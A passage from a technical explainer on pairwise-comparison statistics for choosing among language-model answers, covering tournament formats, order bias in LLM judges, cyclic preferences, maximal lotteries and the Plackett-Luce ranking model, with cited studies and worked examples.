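With random pairing, the number of comparisons needed grows at the same rate, but for a different reason. Some items will not appear in any comparison until the total reaches about half of n times the natural logarithm of n, which is roughly 3,500 for 1,000 items. Noise multiplies the number of comparisons a design requires. Finding only the best candidate takes fewer comparisons than sorting them all. With a perfect judge, it takes n - 1, since every candidate except the winner has to lose once.

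### Tournaments among candidate answers

To use these methods at answer time, a system has a judge model compare the n candidates, fits scores to the verdicts and returns the highest-scoring candidate. Judge calls use most of the compute, and the number of calls depends on which pairs the system chooses to compare.

A round robin compares every pair, which takes n(n - 1)/2 matches. If the system needs only the top candidate, it can count wins instead of fitting scores, since all pairs meet equally often. A knockout pairs the candidates, drops the losers and repeats until one remains, after n - 1 matches. Adaptive pairing uses earlier results to choose the next match. It needs fewer matches because it can favor close ones, and a verdict gives more than twice as much information about the score gap when the two sides are even as when one wins 88 percent of the time. Adaptive schedules also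 give strong candidates stronger opponents, so win totals become misleading and fitted scores are useful again.

In this three-candidate example, repeating comparisons helps much more than changing the format. Suppose A's true chances of winning match the fitted ones, 68 percent against B and 82 percent against C. A knockout with a random draw takes two verdicts and selects A 61 percent of the time. A round robin with one verdict per pair takes three and selects A the same 61 percent of the time, if the system chooses at random when each candidate wins once. With ten verdicts per pair, A has the most wins about 92 percent of the time.

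In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) compared formats on real answers. They sampled eight answers per problem and had judge models decide each match by a vote on five aspects, such as logical soundness and domain knowledge. Each aspect took two judge calls, so each match took ten. One task was to complete a legal chess move after a sequence of moves, and the other was to propose a strong fourteenth move, which a chess engine valued in pawns. Each task had 300 problems, and the answers came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

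| Format | Matches | Legal move, GPT-5.2 | Legal move, Gemini | Best move, GPT-5.2 | Best move, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no selection | 0 | 57.3% | 96.0% | 1.378 | 0.018 |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% | 98.7% | 1.982 | 0.166 |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% | 98.0% | 1.940 | 0.173 |
| Double elimination | 14 to 15 | 72.3% | 99.0% | 1.905 | 0.194 |

In a Swiss tournament, candidates with similar records meet in each round, and nobody drops out. With eight candidates and three rounds, only one can finish unbeaten, and it does so by winning the same kind of matches as a knockout winner. The five additional matches are between candidates that have already lost, so those matches can't change the selection. The differences between the Swiss and knockout rows therefore mostly reflect variation from the draw.

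Double elimination, in which a candidate leaves after two defeats, doubled the number of matches and raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the legal moves task by 2.3 points. That gain is about the size of chance variation, since accuracy ranged from 68.7 to 71.3 percent when Guan and Du redrew the knockout bracket five times for the same task. They also ran a full round robin for these problems, which took 28 matches, four times as many as a knockout, and describe the result as only slightly better.

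One wrong verdict in a knockout can eliminate the best answer. When a correct answer met an incorrect one, the vote favoured the correct answer in 78 to 92 percent of matches, depending on the task and model. A lone correct answer among eight must win three matches, so at those rates it would survive 48 to 79 percent of the time. Guan and Du found that the draw mattered less than these survival rates suggest, because most problems had several correct candidates and eliminating one left others in the bracket. The generator often limited accuracy more than the knockout did. With 16 candidates from GPT-5.2 on problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, 57 percent of problems had no correct candidate, and the knockout missed an available correct answer on only 1.1 percent.

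### Whether comparing beats the alternatives

The knockout with aspect votes gave the best result in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and model that Guan and Du tested. Its advantage came partly from the aspect votes. In one test, they kept the knockout but had the judge say only which solution was better, five times per match. On GPT-5.2's answers to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, this version reached 69 percent, compared with 83 percent for the aspect votes. Returning the most common answer, without a judge, reached 66 percent.

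They also tested the same aspects by having each judge approve or reject one answer at a time and returning the answer with the most approvals. This beat the plain knockout in nine of ten combinations, and the full method usually beat both. Asking specific questions was therefore at least as important as showing two answers together. The full method could also use up to about four times as many input tokens as the approval method, and its rounds had to run one after another.

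Evidence from open-ended prompts is more mixed. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves, where 100 percent means always finding the best answer. It used prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models.

GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways, by grading each answer separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The separate grades tied on 60 percent of pairs, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and their recovery was 21 percent. Direct comparison tied on 4 percent of pairs, and its recovery was 61 percent. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the overall figures. Even so, where the grades tied but the reference labels ranked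 one answer higher, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5 percent of the time.

The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a full round robin.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate grades | Recovery, round robin | Tokens, separate grades | Tokens, round robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 199,087 | 478,549 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 180,389 | 370,950 |

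These samples are small. For both judges, using only four of the six pairs gave slightly better recovery than using all six, probably because of noise or because the additional verdicts were poor. In an earlier analysis of 3,741 prompts, also with four answers each, counting wins from whatever comparisons were available had raised recovery from 21 to 51 percent, but almost none of those prompts had a complete round robin. These results suggest that comparison helps when separate grades tie often and the judge is good at telling similar answers apart. A developer would have to check both conditions on the prompts and candidates the system will face.

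Some systems combine the two kinds of judgment. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), the judge sees two answers together and grades both, and each answer's final score is its average grade over its matches. Every answer gets a score, but some scores rest on more grades than others. With four answers, the first-round losers have one grade each and the finalists have two.

### Order bias in judge models

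Judge models can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Before applying any correction, Guan and Du measured how often their judges chose the answer shown first. Without order bias, the rate should be close to 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, chose the first between 43 and 49 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini, judging GPT-5.2's answers, clearly favoured the second, choosing the first only 32 to 36 percent of the time.

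The direction of the bias can change with the answers. On the Harvard-MIT problems, GPT-5-mini chose the first solution 35 percent of the time when the solutions came from GPT-5.2, but 68 percent of the time when they came from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. For evenly matched answers, these rates correspond to log-odds order effects h of about -0.63 and 0.76. Hunter's algorithm can estimate such an effect together with the strengths, as it does for home advantage in sport. But using a single h for each judge would have improved the results in one of these cases and worsened them in the other.

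An effect of 0.76 is as large as the fitted gap between A and B. If B always came first, the judge would choose each about half the time, and the system would find no difference between them.

Guan and Du therefore had the judge consider every match in both orders. They kept a preference only if the two verdicts agreed and otherwise picked the winner at random. *Knockout LLM Assessment* also tested a correction for order. In a Bradley-Terry fit, counting a disagreement as half a win for each candidate has the same average effect as a random choice but adds less noise. Checking both orders doubles the number of judge calls.

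Swapping positions removes only the bias that depends on position. If a judge prefers long answers or answers in its own style, it will prefer them in both orders, and the matching verdicts will look reliable. Landesberg cites research showing that direct comparison can amplify such preferences, depending on the task and the wording of the prompt.

### Model leaderboards

Public leaderboards apply the same calculations to whole language models. On Chatbot Arena, each vote counts as a win for the model that wrote the preferred answer. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026) describes the site's ranking as based on Elo ratings. These are Bradley-Terry scores on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so one unit of Bradley-Terry score equals about 174 Elo points.

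Small differences in rating correspond to nearly even matches. A model five Elo points ahead of another should win 50.7 percent of their direct comparisons, or about 5,072 out of 10,000. If 73 of those votes went the other way, the order would reverse. Chance alone would put the weaker model ahead in about one of every 13 samples of 10,000 votes, and the lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 19,000 direct votes. A lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence that the top-ranked model is the best.

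A model can also fall behind its closest rival on a leaderboard because of votes between it and a third model. In the thirty-comparison example, A leads B by 15 wins to 10. Changing three of A's wins over B into losses puts B ahead by 13 to 12. Changing six of A's wins over C into losses instead puts C first with 11 wins and drops A behind B, by 9 wins to 10, although no vote involving B has changed.

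More votes reduce random error, but they don't correct mistakes that many voters share or a poor fit between the scoring model and the votes. Alqithami argues that a single ranking is misleading when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and proposes reporting a group of leading models instead. The proposal is theoretical and includes a plan for experiments but no results.

A leaderboard also averages over many prompts, while a selection system has to choose among answers to one. As Landesberg notes, a judge can be accurate enough to rank models on average and still choose poorly between similar answers to a particular prompt. Even a model 100 Elo points ahead should lose about 36 percent of its direct comparisons, so returning the higher-ranked model's answer would often return the worse one.

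## Cyclic preferences and divided raters

Fitting the model produces scores for almost any record of comparisons, even one that no set of scores can describe. Preferences can be cyclic, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Raters can also fall into groups with different preferences, and the top-scoring candidate may then be one that most raters like less than another candidate.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

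Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in seven of ten comparisons. Each candidate has ten wins and ten losses, so all three fitted scores are equal. The model predicts 50 percent for every pair, although one candidate won 70 percent of the comparisons in each pair. Best-of-n has to break a three-way tie, and the K-way rule gives each candidate a probability of one third.

Equal scores are a reasonable summary here, because no candidate has a better record than the others. The outcome is worse when some pairs meet more often. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) shows this with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose raters compare A with B twenty times and each other pair ten times, and the win rates stay at 70 percent. The fitted scores become 0.16 for A, 0 for C and -0.16 for B. Best-of-n now returns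 A, only because A met its easiest opponent more often. The model also predicts that A beats C 54 percent of the time, although A loses to C 70 percent of the time.

Preferences can also be partly cyclic. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) splits preferences into a part explained by score differences and a cyclic part, which favors A over B, B over C, and C over A. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. A cyclic part of size 1 raises the first two by 1 and lowers the third by 1, so A beats B 88 percent of the time, B beats C 88 percent, and A beats C 73 percent. If all pairs meet equally often, each candidate's expected wins are the same as before, so the fitted scores are still 2, 1 and 0. The predicted win rates are too low for A over B and B over C and too high for A over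 C, but A still beats both rivals more often than not and remains the obvious choice. C would beat A more than half the time only if the cyclic part were larger than 2.

The fit doesn't always separate the two parts cleanly. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) explain in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that, with win-loss data, the fit finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, whose scores can mix real superiority with the effects of cycles. They also list two conditions weaker than strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent, the moderate version requires A to beat C at least 70 percent of the time, and the weak version at least 50 percent. A consistent ranking exists as long as the weak version holds, but a cycle violates it.

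### Where cycles come from

A single rater can produce a cycle by using several criteria. Suppose the rater prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and tone. Three answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on tone. A then beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) builds a statistical model on this kind of majority vote and shows that three criteria are enough to reproduce any win rates among three items.

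Unequal noise can also produce cycles. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of Efron's dice, four dice with unusual numbers on their faces. Each die beats the next two times in three, and the fourth beats the first just as often. They also prove that no such cycle can occur if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, as it does in the Bradley-Terry and standard Thurstone models.

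A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. If three raters each hold a different one of the three criteria's rankings, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But a rater with a fixed ranking can agree with at most two of those three preferences, so the three win rates can't add up to more than 200 percent, an average of two thirds. The rates in the first example add up to 210 percent, so if they persisted over many more comparisons, disagreement among consistent raters could not fully explain them.

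### How often cycles occur

Counts of cycles are hard to interpret without knowing how many would arise by chance. If each pair is judged once, a rater who tosses a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25 percent of triples. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly would produce one 13 percent of the time for three outputs with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Under the model, cycles in the two directions are equally likely, so an excess in one direction over many repetitions would be evidence of a real cyclic preference.

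In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues had judge models compare answers from three language models at a time, using the instructions from AlpacaEval, a chat-model benchmark. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) measured cycles in two public preference data sets, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) did the same for long answers to questions.

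| Judge | Source | Triples with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0 to 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9 to 22.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 15.3% |

The rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. *LFQA-HP-1M*, for example, treats a triple as untestable if one answer wins the first two comparisons, because the third comparison then can't complete a cycle. Among the remaining triples, coin tosses would produce a cycle a third of the time.

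GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at close to the coin-toss rate in the AlpacaEval test, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell the answers apart. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles, 8.5 percent, when the three models were similar in quality. Candidates for selection usually come from a single model, so this rate is probably a better guide than GPT-4-Turbo's 4 percent. Some of these cycles came from order bias. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 language models.

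Some researchers treat cycles as errors. *ELSPR* (2025), for example, proposes removing them from the data used to train judge models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that many cycles are systematic. They had seven open-weight models compare jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

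Chawla and colleagues then tested whether a single ordering with the same independent noise for every item could explain the violations of strong transitivity. They rejected this explanation in nearly all cases, even when they held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

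They next fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, in which each comparison follows one of several orderings chosen at random. The mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did, but one ordering was enough in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The extra orderings don't always represent different values. City populations have a correct order, yet the mixture needed the equivalent of almost five orderings to fit OLMo 3 7B's choices about them, which seems more likely to reflect patterns in the model's mistakes.

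Evidence of cyclic preferences in people is older and disputed. Singh and Davidov cite reports of cyclic choices going back to Amos Tversky's work in 1969, and later papers that question how common such choices are. None of the three chains of universities checked earlier in Cattelan's survey forms a cycle. For the car dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues needed the equivalent of 2.6 orderings to describe human answers, but the answers came from many people, so they don't show that any one person was inconsistent. Preference data with only one pair per prompt can't reveal cycles. To measure them, one annotator has to judge all three pairs in a triple, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes for checking an annotator's consistency.

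### When the majority's choice loses

Disagreement can make a single score misleading even when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank blue first, red second and green third, while 40 percent rank red first, green second and blue third. The fitted scores below assume that raters compare all pairs equally often and set green's score to 0.

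| Candidate | Against blue | Against red | Against green | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Red | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Green | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Blue beats each of the others with 60 percent of the votes, but red gets the highest score. When every pair meets equally often, the fitted scores rank candidates by total wins, and red has the most because it beats green every time. The model predicts that red beats blue 58 percent of the time, but the true rate is 40 percent. If green had not been sampled, blue would have a higher score than red.

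Counting total wins is the same as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. With five voters split three to two, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with proving that standard RLHF, which fits Bradley-Terry scores, follows the same rule.

The equivalence depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compare blue with red more than twice as often as they compare either with green, blue gets the highest score. A system that concentrates its comparisons on the two leading candidates can therefore select a different candidate than a full round robin would, even with the same raters.

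Choosing red can be reasonable, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 percent of raters put blue last. If the majority only slightly prefers blue and the minority finds blue useless, red may satisfy people better on average. But the comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels. The Borda count in effect treats the number of candidates ranked between two answers as a measure of strength, and that number depends on which other answers the language model happened to produce.

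The change of winner when green appears violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition in social choice theory that requires the choice between blue and red to depend only on how voters rank those two. The K-way rule satisfies a different property with the same name: if the scores for red and blue stay fixed, adding green leaves the ratio of their choice probabilities unchanged. In the colour example, the comparisons with green change the scores, so the fit can violate the voting condition even though the K-way rule satisfies its own property.

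### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery draws the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival beats the drawn candidate more than half the time. If one candidate beats every other, the lottery always picks it, as it does blue in the colour example. In the cycle with equal rates of 70 percent, each candidate has a one-third chance of winning.

When a cycle is uneven, the lottery can favor a different output than counting wins would. Suppose A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent, and C beats A 70 percent. A has the highest average win rate, but the lottery returns A only 14 percent of the time, B 29 percent and C 57 percent. Most of A's wins come against B, but the lottery gives C the most weight because C usually beats A.

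Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. They simulated raters with fixed rankings and generated 2,048 comparisons for each experiment. They trained one copy with standard RLHF, using a reward model, and another with a self-play method that approximates a maximal lottery.

| Simulated raters | Standard RLHF | Lottery method |
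|---|---|---|
| The split above, with three colours | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same split, without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The results match the theory, including the reversal when green is removed. RLHF's choice of green in the last experiment was arbitrary, since small accidents in training determine which colour gets a slightly higher score. The experiments used one prompt, one-word answers and simulated raters, so they don't measure how often these problems affect real responses.

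Using a lottery to select at answer time requires an estimate for every pair, although the calculation itself is quick. The lottery can also change abruptly when the vote is close. If blue's support against red fell from 51 to 49 percent while red still beat green, the lottery would switch from always returning blue to always returning red. Random errors in a few verdicts could cause that switch. The fitted scores would change only slightly, but best-of-n can also switch abruptly when two scores are nearly equal.

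### Models with more than one number per response

The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represents each response by several numbers instead of one. In its simplest form, response i has two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the model calculates:

log-odds(i over j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j

If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a_i - a_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. In general, we can draw each response as an arrow from the origin to the point (a, b). Response i usually beats j if j's arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i's. Three arrows of length 1, spaced a third of a turn apart, form a cycle in which each response beats the next one anticlockwise 70 percent of the time.

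The model scores each response with one network call and then compares the scores. A network that takes two responses as input can also represent cyclic preferences, but it needs one call for every pair.

On four data sets that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, the General Preference Model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models got 50 to 63 percent right. A single ranking can get at most about 67 percent right, since it can match only two of the three preferences in a cycle. On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses, the General Preference Model raised the average from 74.9 to 82.3 percent with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench's pairs are separate and can't form a cycle, so these gains probably have another cause, such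 as the model's additional parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model with each kind of preference model and tested the results on AlpacaEval. Training with the General Preference Model gave a higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, but it also produced longer responses. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from longer responses.

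The arrows also have difficulty representing a clear winner above a cycle. A fourth arrow can beat A, B and C only if all three lie within the same half-turn, but the arrows in a cycle always spread over more than that. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that using more numbers helps, but that however many the model uses, there is some cycle above which it can't place a winner. This is a serious weakness for selection, because the system needs to find a clear winner.

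Their solution adds an ordinary score difference to the cyclic part, so a response with a high enough score can beat every response in a cycle. They report better results than both earlier models on RewardBench 2, with a gain of 1.23 percent on Gemma-2B-it. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead keeps the General Preference Model's separate dimensions during training and adjusts their weights if a monitor detects drift, to stop the language model from exploiting errors in the scores.

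Models that can represent cycles are also harder to fit. The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood for a fixed set of candidates is concave, so a program that keeps improving the fit will reach the maximum if there is one. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model with a concave log-likelihood can represent a cycle. This matters less for reward models, because training a neural network isn't guaranteed to reach the maximum under any preference model.

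Spearing and colleagues instead keep the scores and add a correction to the log-odds of each pair. A separate correction for every pair would require too much data, so their model groups pairs that need similar corrections. It predicted held-out American League baseball games better than the Bradley-Terry model in all nine seasons they studied.

More accurate predictions still don't determine which answer to return. If a system averages each candidate's log-odds against the others, it again has one score per candidate, and in the symmetric cycle every score is zero. A system that uses a richer model therefore also needs a rule for choosing, such as a maximal lottery.

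### Returning a set or modelling groups

Another way to handle cycles is to return every candidate that could reasonably be called best. The top cycle, one of the sets that Alqithami discusses for ranking models, is the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it. It contains only blue in the colour example and all three candidates in a three-way cycle.

The top cycle can include too many candidates. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, while a fourth candidate, D, loses to A and B but beats C. All four belong to the top cycle, because C beats A and D beats C. The uncovered set is stricter and removes D, because B beats both D and C, the only candidate that D beats. Finding the uncovered set takes more computation, but this hardly matters for a few candidates. The main drawback of both sets is that they can contain several candidates when a user usually wants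 one answer, so the system may still need another way to choose.

When raters disagree, a system can model each group separately. In the colour example, a mixture with two orderings could represent the 60 percent who prefer blue and the 40 percent who prefer red. A system that knew which group a user belonged to could give each user their favourite, which no single score can do. Without that information, it would still have to decide how to weigh the groups.

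Groups of raters are also hard to identify from pooled comparisons. If half the raters rank the answers in one order and half in the reverse, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Records of which rater made each choice can distinguish these cases. In tests on simulated data, Chawla and colleagues' method recovered up to four orderings reliably but did worse with five. Their mixture also can't represent every cycle. Each of its orderings is subject to the 200 percent limit, so no combination can produce three win rates of 70 percent.

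### The case for keeping one score

A single score takes little compute, and a system can use it directly to rank candidates or set selection weights. The better judges in the studies above produced cycles in only a small share of triples, and some of those came from order bias or noise, which developers can reduce without changing the model.

Xu and colleagues, who documented the cycles in judge models, kept the Bradley-Terry model in their solution. AlpacaEval compares every language model with one fixed baseline, so cycles can make the ranking depend on the choice of baseline. They instead compared the models in a round robin and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results, which raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 95.0 to 96.4 percent and the Kendall correlation from 82.1 to 86.3 percent. Chatbot Arena's ranking also gives each model a single score, so this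 test could not have shown what a single score leaves out.

A system that has already run a round robin can check its choice without further comparisons by looking for a candidate that beats every other one. If that candidate also has the highest score, a maximal lottery and both kinds of set would also choose it. If another candidate has the highest score, as red does in the colour example, more comparisons between the two can show whether the conflict is due to noise. If the conflict persists, the developer has to decide whether to choose the answer that wins every direct vote or the one with the best average record.

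## From pairs to K candidates

Pairwise win rates do not determine how often raters will pick each answer when they see three at once. If each rater in the running example mentally ranks the three answers and picks the top one, A's share of the choices could be anywhere between 61 and 73 percent with the same win rates. The K-way choice rule gives a single figure, 66.5 percent, because it adds an assumption about how choices from different sets are related.

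### Luce's choice axiom

Under Luce's choice axiom, the ratio of two candidates' chances of being chosen does not depend on which other candidates are available. If raters pick A 2.72 times as often as B when they see only those two, they must also do so when C is present. The K-way choice rule follows from the axiom in three steps.

1. Offer raters all K candidates and choose one of them as a reference, say C. Define the strength s_i of each candidate as the chance that a rater picks it, divided by the chance that a rater picks C.
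2. The chances of i and j then have the ratio s_i / s_j. By the axiom, they have the same ratio in every smaller set S that contains both.
3. Within S, each candidate's chance is therefore its strength times a common constant. The chances add up to 1, so the constant is 1 divided by the total strength in S.

With the score r_i as the logarithm of the strength, the rule is:

P(i from S) = s_i / (sum of s_j over S) = exp(r_i) / (sum of exp(r_j) over S)

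The strengths of A, B and C are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives shares of 66.5 percent for A, 24.5 percent for B and 9.0 percent for C. Machine learning researchers call this formula the softmax function, and economists call it the multinomial logit model.

A candidate with a high pairwise win rate can still receive a small share of the choices from a large set. Suppose one candidate beats each of 15 equally good rivals 73 percent of the time. Raters who see all 16 together will pick it only 15 percent of the time, although this is still nearly three times as often as any other.

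The first step of the derivation divides by C's chance of being picked, so raters must pick C at least occasionally. Horan points out in *Extended Luce Rules* that real data almost always include options that nobody chooses. The classical rule, Theorem 3 of Luce's 1959 book, gives every option some chance, even an answer in the wrong language, because exp(r) is positive for every finite score. Later versions of the rule allow chances of zero.

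According to Decision Science News, Luce meant the axiom to be simple enough that a failure would show which part needed more detail, and did not present it as the correct theory of choice. One detail he left out is similarity between items, and the axiom can fail badly when two candidates are near copies.

### The same shares from noisy impressions

The K-way rule also follows from the noise model used earlier for pairs, in which a rater's impression of each candidate is its score plus independent Gumbel noise. The rater picks the candidate with the highest of the K impressions. If the impression of i has the value x, the probability that every rival's impression is lower is the product of exp(-s_j exp(-x)) over all rivals j. This product equals exp(-(T - s_i) exp(-x)), where T is the total strength of the K candidates. The remaining steps are the same as for pairs, with T in place of s_i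 + s_j, and they give the K-way rule, s_i / T.

Vojnovic and Yun (2016), in *Parameter Estimation for Generalized Thurstone Choice Models*, treat this as one of a family of models with different noise distributions. The choice of distribution matters more for three candidates than for two. If we flip the Gumbel distribution so that its longer tail is on the left, the difference between two impressions has the same distribution as before, so all three pairwise win rates stay the same. But the shares of picks from all three candidates change. They also change if we instead use normal noise fitted to the same win rates for A over B and B over C.

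| Noise | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (K-way choice rule) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 68.8% | 24.6% | 6.6% |
| Mirrored Gumbel | 70.2% | 24.5% | 5.3% |

With a long right tail, a weak answer occasionally makes an outstanding impression, which helps C. With the mirrored noise, the extreme impressions are mostly bad, and C is rarely picked. No number of pairwise comparisons could distinguish the first row from the third, but with about 250 picks from the full set, the difference in C's share would reach twice its standard error.

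### Rankings by repeated choice

The Plackett-Luce model applies the K-way rule repeatedly, first to all K candidates and then to those that remain. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is therefore:

P(A, B, C) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + s_C) × s_B / (s_B + s_C) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

The last place needs no factor because only one candidate is left to fill it. With K = 2, only the first factor remains, which is the pairwise rule. The probabilities of the other rankings are calculated in the same way.

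| Ranking | First pick | Second pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 48.6% |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 17.9% |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 21.6% |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 2.9% |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 6.6% |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 2.4% |

The ranking that matches the scores is the most likely one, but raters produce it slightly less than half the time. A comes above B in the first, second and fifth rows, which add up to 73.1 percent. If the model holds, rankings therefore give the same pairwise win rates as direct comparisons.

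Luce's axiom covers only a single pick, so it does not alone imply this model for rankings. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen explain in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* that Luce combined it with a second assumption, the Ranking Postulate, which requires a rater who has put A first to fill the remaining places as if A had never been on offer. A rater who picks the best answer carefully and then orders the rest in a hurry would violate the postulate.

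Sorting one set of impressions with Gumbel noise gives the same probabilities as having the rater form new impressions for each place. This is because exp(-x) turns each impression x into a waiting time, with the strongest impression becoming the shortest wait, and candidate i's wait is exponentially distributed with rate s_i. Exponential waits have no memory, so when the first one ends, the time left on each of the others has the same distribution as if it had just started. The next candidate is therefore again selected by strength from those that remain.

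Building the ranking from the bottom gives a different model. At each step, the rater discards one answer as the worst, with probability proportional to 1/s instead of s. This is equivalent to sorting impressions with mirrored Gumbel noise. Every pair keeps its win rate, but C comes last 66.5 percent of the time instead of 70.2 percent. So the Plackett-Luce model includes an assumption about how people rank, in addition to its assumptions about pairs.

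### What a pick or a ranking is worth

Raters can pick one of K candidates, rank the top few, or rank all of them. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the likelihood has one factor for a single pick, two for a ranking of the top two, and K - 1 for a full ranking.

The table below shows how many separate pairwise comparisons would estimate the scores as precisely as each kind of answer, assuming that the candidates are equally strong and raters follow the model exactly. A pick from j candidates is equivalent to 2(j - 1)/j comparisons. A full ranking of four consists of picks from four, three and two candidates, so it is equivalent to 1.5 + 1.33 + 1 = 3.83 comparisons. The last row is for a simpler fitting method that splits the ranking into pairs.

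| Answer from one rater | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pick | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.78 |
| Top two in order | 2.33 | 2.83 | 3.53 |
| Full ranking, full likelihood | 2.33 | 3.83 | 12.34 |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 2.25 | 3.60 | 10.80 |

A single pick is never worth more than two pairwise comparisons, however many candidates the rater sees. Vojnovic and Yun proved the corresponding result for estimation error. With a fixed number of picks from randomly chosen sets of K candidates, the mean squared error under the K-way rule falls in proportion to K/(K - 1) as K grows. The error never drops below half its value for pairs, and moving from two candidates to three achieves half of the largest possible reduction.

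The gain is small because the noise is Gumbel. With uniform noise, where no impression can exceed its score by more than a fixed amount, the error falls roughly as 1/K², or about fourteenfold between K = 2 and K = 10. In a large set, several impressions then lie close to the upper limit, so small score differences determine which is highest. Vojnovic and Yun checked both predictions by simulating 100 picks among ten equally strong items, with 100 repetitions for each set size, and the results agreed with the theory.

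Rankings are more attractive when reading takes most of a rater's time. Reading nine answers two at a time gives 4.5 comparisons. Ranking all nine is worth about 12 comparisons, but picking only the best is worth less than two. A developer who asks people to read nine answers but records only the winner therefore wastes most of their effort.

### Fitting the whole ranking or its pairs

Developers can fit scores to rankings in two ways. The first maximises the Plackett-Luce likelihood of each complete ranking. The second splits each ranking into K(K - 1)/2 pairwise comparisons and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The ranking A, B, C becomes three wins: A over B, A over C and B over C. Splitting is convenient because the same program can handle pairs and rankings of any length.

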